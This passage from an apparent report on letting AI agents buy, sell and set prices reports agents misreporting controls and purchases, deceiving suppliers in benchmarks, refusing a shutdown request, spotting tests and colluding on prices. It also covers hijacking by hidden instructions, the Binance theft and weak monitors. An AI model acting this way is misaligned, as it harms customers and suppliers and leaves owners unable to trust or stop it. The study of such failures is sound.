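Anyone who takes control of an agent gains its authority. An attacker might do this by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads, stealing its credentials or changing its settings. An outside check can still block a forbidden action, as Bellamkonda notes, even when a misleading instruction led the agent to attempt it. An attacker who controlled the pump agent could waste $10,000 in a day on parts from the six listed suppliers, but couldn't send money to a new account without also changing the list.

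The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows that attackers can also use an AI tool to get into other systems. According to the company's account, summarized in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), hackers spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools, then stole $6.34 billion on October 29. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

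People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reports that a cybersecurity expert warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" the day after the theft, before Binance had published its account. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed employees who used AI to write software.

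Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, gives AI a smaller role in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal says that on October 20 the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps relied on older methods that didn't require an AI model, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

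Segal's reading fits the published account best, since the hackers had other ways into engineers' computers. The account doesn't establish whether they could have reached those two without the AI tool. The money also left through an engineer's computer, not through an agent with authority to make payments, so the case provides little evidence about how well spending limits work.

The deployment permission is probably the more useful warning for a company that relies on a policy check. At the bottling plant, an attacker with permission to install software could replace the check itself, and the $5,000 limit would no longer be enforced.

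## How well do agents run a business that buys and sells?

The best public evidence on how well agents run a business comes from small shops that AI agents have run since early 2025, and from simulated businesses. The agents have improved a lot, but they have also lost money to customers who set out to exploit them. In one recent simulation, most agents earned less than an ordinary stock-control formula did.

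### A shop in an office lunchroom

The best-known trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which the company ran with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In early 2025 they set up a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

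The shop lost money. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to the agent buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

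Customers also talked the agent into offering discount codes, and then into applying them to prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why the agent gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed this was a problem and announced that it would drop the codes, but was offering them again within days. A manager can usually expect a correction like that to last, but with this agent it had to be enforced by a setting in the checkout system.

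The agent did some things well, such as quickly finding suppliers for unusual products and refusing orders for harmful substances. But for about a day, starting on March 31, 2025, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

### Store credit at two cents on the dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

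In the report's most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually worked out that the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs what to do and ended up cancelling orders.

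A limit on purchases would have stopped the agent from buying the truck, but not from promising it. An agent that sells also needs a minimum price for each product and a cap on the credit it can issue, and ordinary software can enforce both.

Two other agents described controls that didn't exist. One, running on GPT-5, said a script filled its Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to click the order button. Another, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, said a pricing team reviewed every price change, and named its four members. Checking the settings and logs is therefore a more reliable way to find out how an agent's purchases get approved than asking the agent.

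### Profits, with a person still placing the orders

Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 during this phase. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

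The agent set prices and dealt with customers alone, but it still had no way to pay for anything, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic doesn't say how often the people who placed the orders changed or refused them, so the results can't show how well the agent would have bought by itself. Human review mattered at least once on the earlier machines, when a reviewer stopped an email that an agent had drafted to MIT. The email asked to license MIT's algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

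Anthropic said that forcing the agent to follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, the agent had to check both with its research tools. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. This fits Pochampally's finding that models do well when a written rule determines the answer.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. Anthropic also admits that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts.

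### An AI supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to act as the shopkeeper's chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper had to report to it and get its approval for financial decisions. Anthropic hoped a supervisor would stop the discounts and free gifts.

By the obvious measures, the supervisor worked. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But the supervisor denied just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

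Refunds can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20% discount still leaves a profit of $2, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of $6. If the shop goes from 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month to 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the revenue it gives up rises from $300 to $340. Someone who tracked only discounts would see a fall from $200 to $40. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual amounts, but it suspects that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

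Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model. They sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence" in increasingly ecstatic language. In one message about the quarter's revenue, the supervisor also gave a remaining gap about $64 smaller than the difference between the target and the total it listed. Its rule against prices below a 50% margin was sensible, but a line of code in the checkout could have enforced it without exceptions.

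This evidence comes from one supervisor in one shop, and Anthropic later fixed some of its faults with firmer instructions. A different model, or one whose only job was to refuse, might do better. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its separate role. On this evidence, a company gains more by dividing work between agents than by having one approve another's actions.

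Andon Labs also used AI models to monitor its agents for misconduct. To save money, it gave these models only short stretches of conversation, which often weren't enough to show whether an agent was telling the truth. This is a serious limit when monitoring purchases, because a monitor that can't see the account can't distinguish a false claim that a customer has paid from a true one.

### A futures contract for onions

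During the second phase, an engineer asked the shopkeeper to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The supervisor was enthusiastic. It proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the customer buying the onions elsewhere and the two sides settling the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If the market price had risen to $1, the shop would have owed $140 on onions it never handled.

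Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the supervisor cancelled the plan. Both agents had missed the problem. A spending limit would not have stopped the plan either, because $260 is a small sum. A rule that the agent may only buy and sell goods at a stated price, and must pass any other kind of agreement to a person, would have caught the problem.

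The shopkeeper made a similar mistake when an employee reported shoplifting. It tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and when told this, it replied that its chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

### Two newsrooms try to break it

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their own newsroom, using the setups from both phases. In Futurism's account, one agent ran a large vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive, starting with $1,000. The agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters got the agent to give away its whole inventory.

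Most companies' customers won't put that much effort into cheating a vending machine, so the test is a poor guide to average losses. But some people who use a public refund desk will try that hard, and a message that works once can spread quickly. The test is a good guide to what happens when only the agent's own judgment protects the stock.

Before a conference in June 2026, Fortune had about 25 editors and reporters ask an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees and try to trip it up (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. It also rejected a letter that one editor had forged on hotel stationery, which named senior Fortune staff and said the request was official.

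This is weak evidence of progress since the *Journal*'s test, because the two tested different weaknesses. Refusing to buy a gun depends on safety training that AI providers have worked on for years, and even the Claudius of early 2025 refused dangerous orders. Claudius's weakness was generosity, which Fortune's requests hardly tested.

Vendo's worst failure came during ordinary work, when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A company could catch these false records by checking the agent's list of purchases against suppliers' confirmations every day.

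The agent also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been right, since the agent had no way to verify that the staff member was entitled to ask. Still, a refusal like this is why the owner needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cancelling its card and logins.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna chose the concept, set prices, found the stock and hired staff. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Opus 4.8 by August, according to TechFeed.

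A scheduling failure on the shop's first weekend left Luna looking for staff at the last minute, according to a summary of Business Insider's reporting, *An AI built a boutique with 100000 then panicked when no one*. The title of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna also overstocked candles. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

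The founders were right. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, before counting rent or wages. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last less than eight months. The monthly loss may be smaller, because some of the $40,000 already spent probably went on fitting out the shop and buying its first stock.

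The founders are responsible for some of this. They left off the price tags so that customers would have to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices, according to Shop! Association's summary of a New York Times article. SFGate's reporter needed two attempts to buy a can of soda this way. But the experiment was meant to test decisions about what to sell and how much to charge, and Luna made those. It chose to sell novelty games and scented candles, and it charged $28 for a mug and $10 for a bar of soap.

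Luna was also slow to enforce its own rules. The staff handbook it wrote called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. TechFeed reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals. Luna dismissed the employee in August, after Andon Labs reminded it that the handbook existed, and a person carried out the final step. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the same employee had asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna approved this and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Luna could only send a message, but it could have blocked the purchase if the card had to be unlocked by Luna each time.

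Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. SFGate says that people still have to approve every decision. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for Andon Market's blog, says that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when it gets stuck. Luna's autonomy may well depend on the decision. For example, it might order candles without approval but need a person to approve a dismissal. Logs that separate human decisions from Luna's, which a reader had requested, would settle the question.

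### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, or roughly $5,000, but without the costs, it's unclear whether the café made money. Petersson told Fortune that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities.

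Mona, the AI agent in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), ordered 120 eggs in its first week of ordering stock, although the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

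These mistakes cost little, and a spending limit would not have stopped any of them. They happened because Mona lacked information about the kitchen or failed to take it into account. An agent that orders parts for a factory could make the same kind of mistake by buying a bearing that matches the catalogue but doesn't fit a pump that someone modified years ago. A list of the equipment on site would help, and so would a rule that staff confirm the first order of any new item.

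### What the simulations measure

Unlike a real shop, a simulation can repeat the same period with different agents. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, February 2025), which led to Project Vend, tested models on running a simulated vending machine, including ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, and sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

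The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year, and ranks it by its final bank balance. It adds suppliers that cheat or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Claude Opus 5, which had made $11,182.

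All three models in that September report deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms that a supplier had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark counts only money, so some of this conduct may have raised the scores. With real suppliers, the same conduct could lead to lawsuits and lost contracts. A company that compares agents by profit should also read what they wrote to suppliers.

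Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, ranked only 12th in November on a test of running a vending machine. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model realized it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

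That makes the score hard to interpret. If the model was cautious because it thought the business was fake, it might do better in a real one. It might also treat a real supplier's bankruptcy as a trick. As more models learn about the benchmark from their training data, their scores will be less useful for predicting how they would run a business they have never read about.

### Could a person do better?

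Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year of its benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best published score is about a quarter of that. But Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the office vending machine had done so well that it became boring, and that he doesn't "actually think humans can do much better".

The two claims could both be true, since Petersson was talking about a real machine in a friendly office, while the simulation has dishonest suppliers. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a person's score, and real people might earn much less. But there is even less evidence for the claim about the real machine. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a comparison with a person running the same shop, and Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its agents still needed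 a great deal of human support.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other organizations hand a business over to agents with access to email, telephones and bank accounts. To its credit, it has published detailed accounts of many of its agents' failures.

### A formula that beat four of five agents

A simple method run in the same simulation is a better yardstick than an estimated human score. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides one. Each agent managed 20 vending machines in factories, offices, residential areas and other places for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 Chinese yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Orders took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. Stock expired after 30 or 90 days. *AutoVend* based customer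 demand on sales records from 99 real machines.

The yardstick was a set of ordinary inventory rules with no AI model. It rests on the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many will sell. If running out costs *u* in lost profit per unit, and a leftover unit costs *o*, the seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability

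*u* / (*u* + *o*)

Suppose a drink costs 3 yuan and sells for 5, so a missed sale loses 2 yuan. A leftover bottle can still sell next week and costs about 0.10 yuan in storage and risk of spoilage. The ratio is 2 / (2 + 0.10), or 95%. If weekly sales average 40 bottles and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the target is about 57 bottles. With 20 bottles in stock or on the way, the order is 37. Now suppose a sandwich has the same prices and sales but is worthless by the end of the week. Each leftover then costs 3 yuan, so the ratio is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, and the target falls to about 37.

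The researchers' version estimated demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocked the machines weekly, chose products based on what had sold, and tried small price changes to see whether profit rose. It used only information that the agents could also see.

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Compared with the rules | Stock wasted | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | +47% | 0.60% | 89% |
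| Inventory rules | 210,970 | | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | −30% | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | −37% | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | −51% | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | −57% | 0.60% | 42% |

All five agents made money in each of their three runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol outperformed the rules, and it did so every time. A company that looked only at its rising bank balance wouldn't have known that a much cheaper method could have doubled Claude Sonnet 5.5's result.

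Judging the agents by a single measure would also have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and came closest to the best prices for the items it had on its shelves, but it stocked so little that machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days. GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most despite having by far the worst pricing. Shi and colleagues estimate that better prices would have added about 30 yuan of gross profit per machine per day, or roughly 109,000 yuan over the run.

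Many of the errors were simple. In one run, Kimi K3 looked only at the total stock and tried to send out 49 batches of products that the warehouse didn't have. In another, it kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including one that wasn't selling and already had 2,158 units in stock. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to deliver four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a set of impossible deliveries, then attempted the same ones five days later. Ordinary software could block most of these errors, for instance by refusing to reorder any product with more than 60 days' supply in stock.

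The agents didn't clearly get better with experience either. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, although changes in season and stock levels may explain part of that.

The comparison has limits. All the runs took place in one simulated world, where the researchers assumed how customers react to prices instead of measuring it. Several of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, are cheaper than their makers' best. The instructions didn't suggest any strategy, and an agent told to use the newsvendor formula might have matched the rules easily. For routine reorders, then, a company should probably let a formula set the quantities and use the agent for what the formula can't do, such as finding a replacement when a supplier runs out.

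GPT-6.1 Sol's result is still a good reason to try more than the formula. The model earned about 98,000 yuan more than the rules did, and the researchers' figures imply that it cost only around $240 per run. The AI costs that sank Andon Market would hardly matter to a business of this size. Other simulations test different parts of the job. For example, RetailBench covers a supermarket with aging stock, and MerchantBench covers an online shop where decisions take time to show results. In E-Commerce Bench, one agent runs up to four online shops that share a warehouse.

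### Running an agent beside the business

Petersson advises large companies to build an AI-run shadow copy of themselves and see where it fails. This is fairly easy for purchasing. A bottling plant could give an agent last year's stock records week by week, let it draft orders without sending them, and compare those drafts with what the plant's buyers ordered and what a reorder formula would have ordered. If the agent can't beat the formula on filters and bearings, the plant has little reason to let it choose the quantities.

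A shadow copy is much less useful for testing sales and refunds, because nobody has a reason to persuade it to give away stock. To test those, the plant would have to invite people to cheat the agent, as Anthropic did, and give the agent a small budget that the plant can afford to lose.

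## How much freedom do companies give agents to set prices?

Companies often let software change prices without asking anyone, but usually only between a minimum and a maximum. A spending limit doesn't help here. A purchase order states how much the company will pay, whereas a price is an offer to everyone who sees it, and the company can't know in advance how many people will accept. If an agent lists a $24 case of drinks at $2.40, each sale is tiny, and the loss depends on how many customers buy before someone notices. (A later section covers whether the company has to honour such a price.)

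### What a wrong price costs

Suppose the bottling plant also sells its drinks online. A case costs the plant $15, including delivery, and sells for $24. At 20 cases an hour, the plant makes $180 an hour. One evening the agent misplaces a decimal point, bargain hunters spread the news, and sales jump to 200 cases an hour, each at a loss of $12.60. The cost of the error is

(normal hourly profit − hourly profit at the wrong price) × hours until someone corrects it

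or $2,700 for every hour that the price stays up. The table shows how different limits would change the result, with invented sales figures for each price.

| Control | Lowest price reached | Cases sold per hour | Time at that price | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.40 | 200 | 12 hours | $32,400 |
| Pause after 60 sales in an hour | $2.40 | 200 | 18 minutes | $810 |
| Price floor of $16 | $16.00 | 40 | 12 hours | $1,680 |
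| No more than a 10% change per day | $21.60 | 24 | 12 hours | About $260 |

The daily change limit looks best, but it only slows the price's fall. Five cuts of 10% on successive days would take the price to $14.17, which is below cost, so the plant needs a price floor as well. A pause stops all sales until someone restarts them. If that took until morning, the plant would lose about another $2,100 in ordinary profit. Returning to the last approved price instead would avoid most of that loss. A pause also doesn't help with a product that sells twice a week.

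A price floor prevents losses only if it is based on current costs. If the cost of a case rises to $17 and nobody updates the file, a $16 floor allows sales at a loss. The plant should also apply the floor to the price after discounts, because a 20% coupon cuts an $18 price to $14.40. A person can approve exceptions when selling below cost makes sense, such as when drinks are about to expire.

A person should also handle pricing for new products and promotions. A new product has no sales history, so the software has no baseline to show whether 60 sales in an hour reflect strong demand or a mistyped price.

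Overpricing usually costs less than underpricing. At $240 a case, the plant would probably sell nothing and lose the $180 an hour it normally makes. A price ceiling is still useful, especially when the agent bases its price on another seller's.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers with no ceiling on their prices listed new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

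Eisen watched the prices for a week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27% a day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. At 27% a day, it takes only 51 days to get from $134.97 to the peak.

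Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. Together, the rules kept pushing prices up, as any two such rules will if the product of their multipliers is above 1. If the product is below 1, as when two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, prices fall until they reach a floor.

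A $500 ceiling in either seller's software would have ended the climb within about a week. If bordeebook had stopped at $500, profnath would have stopped at $499.15. Limiting bordeebook's increases to 10% a day would have helped much less, since the price would still have passed $17,000 after the same 51 days.

An AI agent can still get into a similar price climb, even if it might recognize that $23 million is an absurd price for a book. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language-model agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without any. From the third round on, the agent matched the rule's price and the two split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price. The climb stopped only in round 21, when both reached the highest price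 the experiment allowed, and they stayed there. This result comes from a single run.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking prices at Zillow

Price floors and ceilings catch prices that are obviously wrong, but they are much less useful when a company gets thousands of prices slightly wrong in the same direction, as the American property company Zillow did. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so it needed a good forecast of the resale price to set a good purchase price.

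In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Michigan Public (2021) reported that the program had lost about $304 million in the third quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. The company planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

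The loss comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021), Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 on average. The error was therefore roughly 8% of a typical price. A manager looking at a single offer of $431,000 for a $400,000 house would probably have seen nothing strange.

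The loss was so large because the errors were in the same direction. If each of the 9,680 forecasts had been off by $31,000 in a random direction, most of the errors would have cancelled out, leaving a typical net gain or loss of about $3 million (31,000 × √9,680). The actual loss was about a hundred times larger.

A company can overpay for houses even when its pricing model is right on average, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. If half of its offers are 8% too high and half are 8% too low, owners with high offers will accept more often, and the company will overpay for most of the houses it buys. It's unclear how much this contributed to Zillow's losses, but any agent that makes offers to people who know more than it does about what they're selling has the same problem.

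Approving offers one at a time wouldn't have fixed this. A limit on unsold homes could have reduced the damage. For example, a rule allowing three purchases for every two completed sales would have held Zillow to about 4,500 purchases that quarter. Comparing resale prices with the forecasts each week could also have helped, although this works slowly when each house needs renovating first. Zillow had already stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a backlog of renovations.

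### What companies let software change in 2026

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that minimum and maximum prices are standard in ordinary repricing tools, such as RepricerExpress for Amazon sellers. AI agents now work within similar limits. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced in September that Amazon's assistant for independent sellers can adjust prices and restock products even when the seller isn't logged in. Previously it acted only when a seller asked. Sellers set the assistant's limits, and it keeps an audit trail of its actions.

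The assistant has moved from acting after approval to acting alone within limits. Westmoreland, an Amazon vice president, supports the change by saying that sellers accept the assistant's recommendations more than 90% of the time. That could mean the recommendations are good or that sellers barely read them. A better test would be whether sellers who accepted a price change earned more than similar sellers who didn't.

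Large companies reveal less about how much authority their pricing software has. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as users of generative AI for pricing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Delta's announcement that it uses the technology to determine a portion of its domestic fares. That description would fit both an airline whose software can change fares by up to 3% without approval and one whose analysts approve every change. Bichler and colleagues mention designs from some vendors in which an agent prepares price changes or promotions and an operator approves them.

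Letting an agent set prices freely between a floor and a ceiling seems reasonable for a small seller with hundreds of products, because nobody would check most of those prices anyway. The case is weaker for a company that sells a few expensive products, where an analyst can review each change. An agent's skill at running a business isn't evidence that it prices well, as the top earner in Shi and colleagues' vending-machine simulation showed.

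### High prices without an agreement

A price between the floor and the ceiling can still cause legal trouble. US antitrust law bans competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a company to watch its rivals' prices and match them. Economists worry that pricing agents could reach cartel prices without any agreement for a prosecutor to find.

In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents, each working for a different firm, set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could write notes to itself, but the agents couldn't communicate with each other. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

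The researchers told every agent to maximize long-run profit and never suggested cooperating. They compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they reminded the agent that undercutting its competitor would usually increase sales volume. Prices in the last 50 rounds of those runs averaged 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the second, they only repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and prices were even higher, with profits close to a monopolist's.

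Avoiding a price war seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers restarted the experiment from an earlier point, an agent charged more if they replaced its notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and less if they inserted one about undercutting. Both effects were small, at around 0.04, but they show that the agents' own notes affected their prices.

A company can't rule out this behavior by asking the model about it. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it wouldn't.

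The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker result with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profitability instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting reminder, the average price fell below the competitive price.

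Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but didn't bring them all down to the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding another seller worked best. A company can easily use the first two on its own agent, but it has little reason to choose the second unless it expects to get caught.

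### How fragile are the high prices?

Keppo and colleagues argue that such experiments exaggerate the danger because they mostly pit identical agents against each other. They tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, varying how far ahead the agents looked, what they could see and how many competed.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that value future profits | 22% |
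| One of the two cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One of the two sees less of its rival's price history | 7% |
| One of the two runs on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents that value future profits | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

These results suggest that a market is fairly safe if it has five or more sellers or if the sellers' agents work in different ways. The results for three sellers and for models of different sizes are less reassuring. When the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed, so prices stayed high. Competing sellers may also become more alike. If several sellers of the same product use Amazon's assistant, their agents may have similar models and information. That wouldn't prove coordination, but it would make the market more like the experiments with identical agents.

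Some evidence from real markets is consistent with this. Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted them. Those algorithms predate language-model agents. Keppo and colleagues say companies have adopted these agents too recently for much public data to exist.

The information an agent receives may affect its prices more than its instructions do. Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard pricing algorithms usually end up pricing near cost in such a market. The agents kept prices high when they saw a full record of rivals' prices and set a new price each round, but moved towards the competitive price when they saw only summaries of their own results and revised their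 pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. In a related market with less intense competition, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history had the largest effects. The researchers ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

The agents with less information still earned their owners 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard pricing algorithms, mostly by undercutting. The agents that kept prices high were easier to exploit. One algorithm stayed just below such an agent's price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds, until the agent gave up its high price. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble and exploitation by rivals could therefore start by giving its agent the company's own costs and sales, and add competitors' prices only where they clearly improve the results.

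### RealPage and California's AB 325

The best-known legal case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords used the software to share private information and keep rents high. Unlike the agents in the experiments, the landlords shared software and, according to the government, private data.

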